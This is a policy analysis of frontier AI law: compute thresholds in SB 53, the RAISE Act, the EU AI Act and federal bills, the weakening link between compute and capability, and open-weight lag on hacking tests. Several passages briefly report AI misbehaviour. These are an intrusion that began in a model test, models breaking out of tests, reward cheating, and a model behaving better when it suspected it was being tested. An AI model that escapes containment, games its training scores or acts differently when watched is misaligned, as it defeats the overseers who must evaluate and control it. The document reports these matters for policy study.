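| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Much the same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
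| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Chiefly large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Not compared here |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules, in force | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the Commission designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

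### Three invented developers

Three made-up companies illustrate the effect of these choices. Developer A has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $20 billion a year. Developer B has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, publishes the weights and earns $300 million a year. Developer C also earns $20 billion a year, but its newest model took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations. All three offer their models in California and in the EU.

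| Developer (invented figures) | Under SB 53 | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion | Large frontier developer, with every duty | Systemic-risk duties |
| B: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, open weights, $300 million | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| C: 8 × 10²⁵ operations, $20 billion | No duties, unless it has trained a larger model | Systemic-risk duties |

A exceeds every threshold. B's compute is three times the European threshold but less than a third of California's. If B trained a successor with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would become a frontier developer in California and have to file transparency and incident reports. With revenue of $300 million, it still wouldn't need a risk framework, even though it would be publishing weights that nobody could withdraw.

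If C has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, California treats it like B, despite C's $20 billion. But further training of C's new model with just over 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take the total past 10²⁶, so C's lawyers would need to keep counting operations after release.

Now suppose C trained an older model last year with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so C is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It must publish a risk framework and follow the whistleblower rules. But the framework and the transparency reports concern frontier models, and C's newest model isn't one. If C has found a more efficient way to train, California could get detailed reports on C's weaker model and none on its stronger one. If C made the new model by continuing to train the old one, though, the old model's operations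 would count towards the new model's total, and the new model would be a frontier model too.

In the EU, C's newest model is covered regardless of C's history, because it exceeds the threshold by itself. Each older model that C still offers there has to meet the rules separately. The possible fines also differ between the EU and California. For A or C, the EU maximum of 3% of turnover is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is 0.005% of their annual revenue. For B, 3% would be $9 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies instead.

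On these figures, the EU rules cover all three companies and California's law perhaps only one, regardless of whether their models are open. The EU rules are broader mainly because their threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate dangerous models that fall below it. That power is useful only to the extent that the Commission knows about such models and is willing to designate them.

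### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The oldest, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), exists in two versions. The July version uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California but adds two tiers above it, based on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

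| Tier in the July text | Additional test | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Risk framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

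This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that spending matters only for companies that have already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. Developer C could spend $15 billion and have no obligations if all its models stayed below that compute threshold. The laboratory with $5 billion and no sales would again avoid the upper tiers.

The July text also lets the new regulator, an under secretary in the Commerce Department, raise the thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if the main problem is that the thresholds will cover too many harmless models as training runs grow. But if better methods let people build dangerous models with less compute, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to lower them. The bill nonetheless tells the under secretary to set thresholds that include the developers who present catastrophic risk, which may be impossible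 if the thresholds can only go up.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also creates a difficulty with open models. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help is "not publicly available", so once an open-weight model offers the same help, a frontier developer might argue that its own model adds no risk. A separate clause supports the opposite reading, because it excludes publicly accessible information only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Congress would do well to settle which rule governs, because developers will have more reason to make this argument as open models catch up.

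The bill is stronger than SB 53 for the developers it covers. Theft of model weights counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover the internal models that rules about sales cannot reach. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

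In return, the July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate the organisations that deploy AI and the people who use it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for this version, which is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

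On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws remain in force. The full text was still not out ten days later, and some of the July bill's thresholds may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, had not formally joined the new one.

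They consider the revised FRONTIER Act the mildest of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent bodies for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic backers, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards before they are deployed internally or externally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

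Of the three, SAFE deals most directly with AI that speeds up AI research. Under it, a federal body could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would let the government forbid fully automated AI research. SAFE's main weakness, they note, is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. MONITOR's licence applies at release, so it would restrict less of a company's internal work.

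| Proposal | Where in the supply chain it acts |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | The original developer, from training to release; emergency orders include internal use |
| FRONTIER, revised summary | The original developer; stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR | The developer, before release |
| SAFE | The developer, before internal use and before release, and afterwards through liability |

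All three place their main duties on developers. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies to whoever operates a system for others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Homeland Security Department could order such a system to slow down or stop.

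Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face that prompted it. The bill might not apply if the same thing happened again, because it covers systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The intrusion began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

### The voluntary federal review

While Congress debates, the federal government already reviews some models before release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses neither compute nor revenue to decide which models are covered. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides what score on the classified cyber tests makes a model a "covered frontier model". A cheaply trained model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking.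 This addresses the problem of developer C, but a company can't calculate beforehand whether its model will qualify. The tests could also miss a model that is skilled in biology but poor at hacking.

Developers may ask whether a model qualifies before giving the government early access of up to 30 days. The order expressly creates no authority for compulsory licensing, but companies have felt more pressure than that suggests. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said it was acting under pressure from the administration and didn't want the process to become permanent.

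The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". That fairly describes OpenAI's experience, but a real licensing law would at least include published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finished its framework in early August and kept it private. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

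The known details come mostly from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next day that open models would be exempt. Accounts of the exemption differ slightly. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says it covers open-weight models from American companies, while The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* focuses on Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports wording under which nothing in the framework restricts open models once a developer has released them. That wording, read narrowly, could still permit a review before release, but the other reports suggest that no such review will happen.

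If they are right, the exemption creates an odd incentive. An American company with a powerful model can submit to the review and perhaps delay its launch, or it can publish the weights and skip the review. The government would then examine models that their developers can still switch off, but not published models, which nobody can switch off. Commercial interest will stop most companies from giving away their best work to avoid a month's delay, but the rule still favours the less reversible choice.

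National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross explained the exemption by saying the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and warned that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it emerged from the process. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the White House seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, said the treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", which the administration probably didn't want.

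Separately, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a safety accord with the administration, but no open-weight developer from China has. On 3 December the signatories agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The promised controls should help with models that break out of tests, if the companies implement them.

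### Developers based abroad

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. As written, several of the laws apply to these companies. SB 53 has no rule limiting it to developers based in California, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside the state. The July FRONTIER text covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market.

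A regulator must still find out whether the company has crossed the threshold. Outsiders can download an open-weight model and measure its abilities, which is an advantage over a closed one. But they can't reliably determine its training compute from the weights, because the model may have had extra training that the developer never disclosed. A compute threshold therefore works best with a developer that keeps honest records and shares them with the regulator. The European power to designate models by capability is more useful when training compute can't be verified.

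The regulator also has to make the company obey, so a law's practical reach depends less on its wording than on how much business the developer wants to keep in the jurisdiction. Suppose California fines a Chinese start-up $1 million for publishing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without a transparency report. If the start-up has no American office, bank account or paying customers, the state has nothing to seize, and courts in one country generally won't collect another country's fines. A company such as Alibaba has more to lose because it sells cloud services abroad.

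Article 54 of the EU's AI Act requires a foreign provider of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open. The Commission can fine the provider and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers could persuade a company with European customers to test its models properly before release. But if the company refused, or complied too late, a recall order wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded. A developer may also try to exclude Europe in its licence, as Tencent did with Hunyuan-Large in 2024. That may help the developer's legal position without stopping Europeans from obtaining the weights.

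An American company that hosts the Chinese model is easier to find, but the state laws mostly leave it out because it didn't train the model. If a New York firm used its own servers to run a Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the RAISE Act would cover the model because it operates in New York, but the duties to write a framework and report incidents would belong to the developer in China. The Act does set a fine of $1,000 a day for any person who operates a large developer's model without a current registration. An ambitious regulator might try to fine a host under this provision, although only the developer has to register.

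The July FRONTIER bill has a similar gap. Its emergency orders would restrict what a frontier developer does with a model, and Trahan's office described them as the exclusive federal means of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order against Moonshot would have little effect because the company is in Beijing. If the federal government tried to stop American hosts from serving Moonshot's model because of the same risk, the hosts could argue that the exclusivity clause doesn't allow it.

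The voluntary review has even less influence over foreign developers. It works because American companies want good relations with their government, and one of Axios' sources said "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

Axios lists several other tools that American officials have considered. In 2025 the administration weighed an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered restricting supply chains and using the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to do certain kinds of business. Security agencies discussed a public warning against using Chinese models. These measures would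 work mainly through American hosts, suppliers and customers, whom American courts can reach even when they cannot reach the developer.

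## Why training compute is a weakening guide to capability

California, New York and the European Union all start by counting the operations used to train a model, so their laws depend on how well that count predicts what the model can do. The count was a good guide when lawmakers first adopted it, but it has become less reliable since. In December 2026, Anthropic published the clearest evidence so far of the extent of this decline.

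### Why lawmakers chose compute

The fullest defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The paper begins with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts text. Better prediction usually brings better performance on other tasks, including dangerous ones such as hacking.

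A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. A high threshold spares small firms, and evading it is largely self-defeating, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will normally end up with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler called training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and proposed using it as a first filter. A company whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A law could require some precautions straight away, as long as the company could drop them if the results were reassuring.

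In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk at all well and warned that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler, writing partly in response, argued that she had misjudged what the thresholds are for, since existing rules mostly use them to decide which models to examine more closely.

Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some tests and paperwork. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody has to run the second stage on a model below the threshold. The filter works only if few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

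### How better algorithms lower the cost of an ability

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, through better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. Suppose a certain level of ability takes C operations today, and that efficiency improves g-fold every year. After t years, the same ability takes

C / gᵗ

operations. To find how long a tenfold fall takes, set gᵗ equal to 10, which gives t = log 10 / log g.

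How long it takes for the training compute needed for a given capability to fall tenfold depends heavily on g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts g at about six, which implies about 15 months. If efficiency only triples each year, the same fall takes about 25 months.

| Time elapsed | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it improves sixfold |
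|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train then would take only about 10²⁵ by the end of December 2026. The law's threshold would still be 10²⁶, so developers could build models with that ability using about a tenth of the compute at which the law applies.

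The same formula shows why the strongest uncovered model keeps improving. If training methods become six times as efficient in a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations will be about as good as one that would have needed 6 × 10²⁶ with the older methods. Researchers call this larger figure the model's effective compute. Heim and Koessler report that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. A developer with that growth and sixfold better methods each year would multiply its effective compute by 24 annually. If it stopped enlarging its training runs, its effective compute would still grow sixfold a year.

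Ho and colleagues inferred the sixfold figure from test scores, and newer models are more likely to have had special training in reasoning or to have been tuned for well-known tests, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from those changes. Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design is four times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. If real improvements behave like this, a large company can cut a training run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations roughly as the formula predicts, but a hobbyist with a few chips will gain much less.

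Algorithmic progress could also speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's report on the company's research, expects this to happen as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. If AI doubled the pace, so that a year's sixfold improvement took six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in less than eight months, and few legislatures could amend a statute that often.

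### o1-mini and the gains after pretraining

Scaling laws describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have made many of their largest gains in a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or other subjects, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way, usually called reasoning models, learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

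OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was one of the first. It was a small, cheap model, and five months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger one that wasn't trained to reason in this way. Ho and colleagues make it possible to compare the two. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

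score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute, as in the earlier formula), D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this equation to all the results at once puts every model on one scale, including models with no tests in common.

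| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini, at its high reasoning setting | 2.16 |
| GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting | 2.65 |

On this scale o1-mini is ahead of GPT-4.5 by 0.07, equal to about six weeks of progress at the frontier. That gap is too small to rank the two with confidence, but a regulator using training compute would have expected GPT-4.5 to be clearly ahead. Though a small model, o1-mini had already covered about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

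Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Internal data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show the same thing. Both companies published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) presents these losses alongside Anthropic's internal capability index.

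| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The two companies measured loss on different data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, so their losses can't be compared with each other. Comparisons within each company are safer. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

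Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a law that counts every stage of training will pick up some of this. But Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases that they knew of. That was sensible advice in early 2024. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which suggests that counting pretraining alone could miss a lot.

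Training compute does not include inference compute, the compute used to run a model. If a model can break into a particular computer system in 1% of independent attempts, someone who lets it try 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Repeated attempts are more useful for hacking, where success is usually obvious, than for designing a pathogen, where each failed attempt might take weeks in a laboratory. A person with a large budget may therefore achieve more with a model below the training compute threshold than a person with a small budget can with a model above it.

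### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders could mostly only guess how much compute had been used to train the leading models. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

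Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better algorithms than to extra compute. 机器之心 reports that the same post makes a stronger prediction, that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but the size of any one run would no longer be a good guide to the resulting model's capability.

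Under SB 53, these Claude models are in the same position as the hypothetical Developer C's newest model. Anthropic may still publish safety reports on them, as it has long done, but the law's requirement to publish one for each new frontier model wouldn't apply.

The disclosure fits Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. So at both companies, a newer and better model doesn't necessarily take more training compute than an older one.

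It fits less well with some published guesses about Claude. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov recalled guessing that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series began with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and revised the estimate after Anthropic's statement. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. The company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

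That reading seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the disclosure. The statement concerns released models, so it doesn't establish how much compute went into the three unreleased models that also appear in Kaplan's charts. If Anthropic's best models did exceed the threshold, SB 53 still covers the company and the models that matter most today. The law would not cover models slightly behind them, which may still be better than any that existed when Newsom signed it.

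The episode also shows how poorly outsiders can apply the test. Nesov's guess was careful and drew on prices, chip performance and the cost of serving each model, but it was probably too high by a factor of at least three. A regulator using similar methods could easily misclassify a model.

McCandlish said publicly that a trigger of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside regulation, according to IT之家. This is best read as Anthropic's view, because the models involved belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring in more Claude models than rivals' models because, he says, Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit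 for supporting a rule that would affect it most, although the claim of efficiency is also good publicity for its engineering.

### What counts as training compute

Even a regulator with full access to a developer's records has to decide which operations to add up. The basic arithmetic is simple. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching 10²⁶ in a year would take roughly 10,000 chips.

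Training compute is hard to measure when training has no clear beginning or end. The EU AI Act's preamble suggests counting the operations used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model produces to train another. This closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise do much of the work with a large model and then train a small one on its answers. But a company may use the same synthetic data for several models. If generating the data took 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the company trains four models on it, the regulator could add all of those operations to each model's total, or only a quarter of them. If each model's other training took 7 × 10²⁵ operations, its total would exceed 10²⁶ only under the first method.

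Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out later training partly because developers repeat it often and much of it happens at other companies. Their approach gives a stable number that needs measuring only once, but it omits the stage that made o1-mini so capable. Counting all training compute better reflects how developers now build models, but it requires someone to keep updating the total after release, as Developer C's lawyers would have to.

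The boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning is also becoming less clear. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that algorithmic progress can blur it. Kaplan warns that if rules restricted pretraining alone, a developer could move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage and run much the same computation under a different name.

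The amount of training compute also depends on the number format, because chips can perform more operations per second if they store each number less precisely. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in a common 16-bit one, while older chips were usually only twice as fast. A Rubin cluster that could perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months in the 16-bit format could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ in the same time in the 8-bit format. A threshold between these two figures that treats all operations alike would cover only the 8-bit run, although both runs used the same machines for the same time. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, but not the format, may also misjudge the training compute by a factor of four.

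### Thresholds that cover too many models

A fixed threshold can also be too low. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed the European and American thresholds as companies buy more chips. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

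| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Each year would add more models than the year before. A regulator set up to examine a handful of frontier models could have to examine a hundred or more, many of them well behind the leaders. The first filter would then save the regulator much less work.

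These are counts of models, and one company may be responsible for several. Some of the models may never be sold in the EU, and others may generate images or video, which the rules for general-purpose AI might not cover. The counts may also miss some models, because the database behind the forecast contains only notable ones, and Kumar and Manning left out companies that modify someone else's. Anthropic's disclosure gives a new reason to expect fewer models above 10²⁶ than forecast. The forecast assumes that developers will keep increasing the size of their largest training runs, but a company that can reach the frontier without doing so may prefer to use its chips for research or customers.

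Whether covering 165 models would be a mistake depends on the threshold's purpose. At the sixfold rate of improvement, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2028 would be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed danger, such as a model able to guide a novice in making a pathogen, it should fall as efficiency improves, and many of the 165 models might need examining. If it is meant to watch the most advanced models for dangers nobody has yet seen, it should rise as those models use more compute. These purposes correspond to Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier", and no single threshold can serve both.

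Heim and Koessler acknowledged this difficulty. They wrote that a threshold might need to be lowered as algorithms improve, or raised if evidence shows that the models above it are harmless or if a growing number of small developers would have to comply. They also thought the right level depends on how well society can withstand an attack, which a count of operations can't measure.

### Proposed repairs

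A regulator could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, and found that it would catch a manageable and fairly stable number of new models, a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But the rule assumes that the largest runs produce the most capable models. If one developer trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶ and exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. One company's very large run could therefore exempt its more efficient rivals from regulation. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

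Anthropic's proposed cut to 10²⁵ would immediately cover more of the efficient models, and applying it only to large developers would protect small firms. But at the sixfold rate, efficiency gains would cancel out the cut in another 15 months. A law could lower the threshold automatically each year, but the legislature would have to choose a rate in advance. If it assumed sixfold progress and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years.

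Effective compute is a more direct correction because it multiplies the raw count by the efficiency of the methods used. Heim and Koessler considered it a better guide to risk than raw compute, but harder to measure. The multiplier depends on techniques that developers guard closely, so companies would in effect be reporting their own multipliers. If Davidson is right about scale, the multiplier also changes with the size of the training run.

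Pachocki proposes using pretraining loss instead. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as extra compute, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It has also stayed informative across generations of models, even as older tests became too easy. However, a legal limit set between o3's loss of 0.902 and GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

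Kaplan raises this objection and, by 机器之心's account, two others. One is that developers can easily make loss worse on purpose. A developer could change how it winds down the learning rate near the end of pretraining and get a poorer loss with little or no harm to the finished product. The other is that a limit on loss might push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed scoring program can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, Kaplan reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated audits, with misbehaviour scores ranging from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary, because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

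Tests of the finished model avoid most of these problems. Their results reflect gains from every stage of training, and a company could make its model look weak on a broad set of tests only by selling a worse product or lying to its auditors. Kaplan therefore wants to combine loss with a general capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

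Capability tests, like the classified cyber tests in the federal government's voluntary review, can't warn a regulator before a model is trained. And if the law applies only to models that have failed a test, someone must first decide which models to test. Testing every model would burden the small developers that compute thresholds were designed to spare. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests as the second. This can still work if the compute threshold is low enough to include efficient models, but a lower threshold brings back the long list of models that Kumar and Manning predicted. A regulator could shorten the list by also considering the number of users, as the European Commission may when it designates models, but that number is unavailable before release and is a poor measure of the risk from a model that only a few criminals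 want to use.

The Anthropic disclosure is less of a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger than for the other proposed fixes. If compute remains essential for research even as single training runs stop growing, a frontier company will still have an enormous research budget. The trigger would still cover Anthropic however few operations each Claude model took to train, and nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data counts.

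But a spending trigger covers the companies that reach an ability first, and the cost of matching them keeps falling. Suppose matching a certain ability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls sixfold a year, as the compute does. After two years it would cost about $28 million. A company that spent that amount would fall far below the trigger, even though the company that spent the first billion would still be regulated.

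## How closely open-weight models follow the frontier

A company that matches a frontier model at a fraction of the original cost can also publish the weights. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, a government can still limit who uses the ability by supervising the closed model's developer. Afterwards, anyone with suitable hardware can use it by running the open-weight model.

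### How to measure the lag

Evaluators measure the lag between open and closed models by giving both the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a new open one, and counting the months between the two releases. If the first closed model to score 60% on a test was released in January and the first open-weight model to do so was released in June, the lag on that test is five months.

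Measuring the gap in months between release dates leaves out a good deal. Closed developers may use a model internally for months before selling it, so its abilities exist before its release date. The number of months also doesn't show how much the leading models have improved in that time. The measured gap depends on which tests the evaluator picks, and a developer can train a model to do well on the famous ones. Two models with the same score may still differ in price, in how reliably they finish long jobs and in how readily they help a criminal.

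### The British study of July 2026

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June.

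The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, 19 suit those with three to ten, and eight need a decade or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) each.

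The second part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps in order, moving through four sub-networks and about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, about 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 months older |
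| The Last Ones | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Price of a full network run (about $85 for either Opus model) | $46 | $1.19 |
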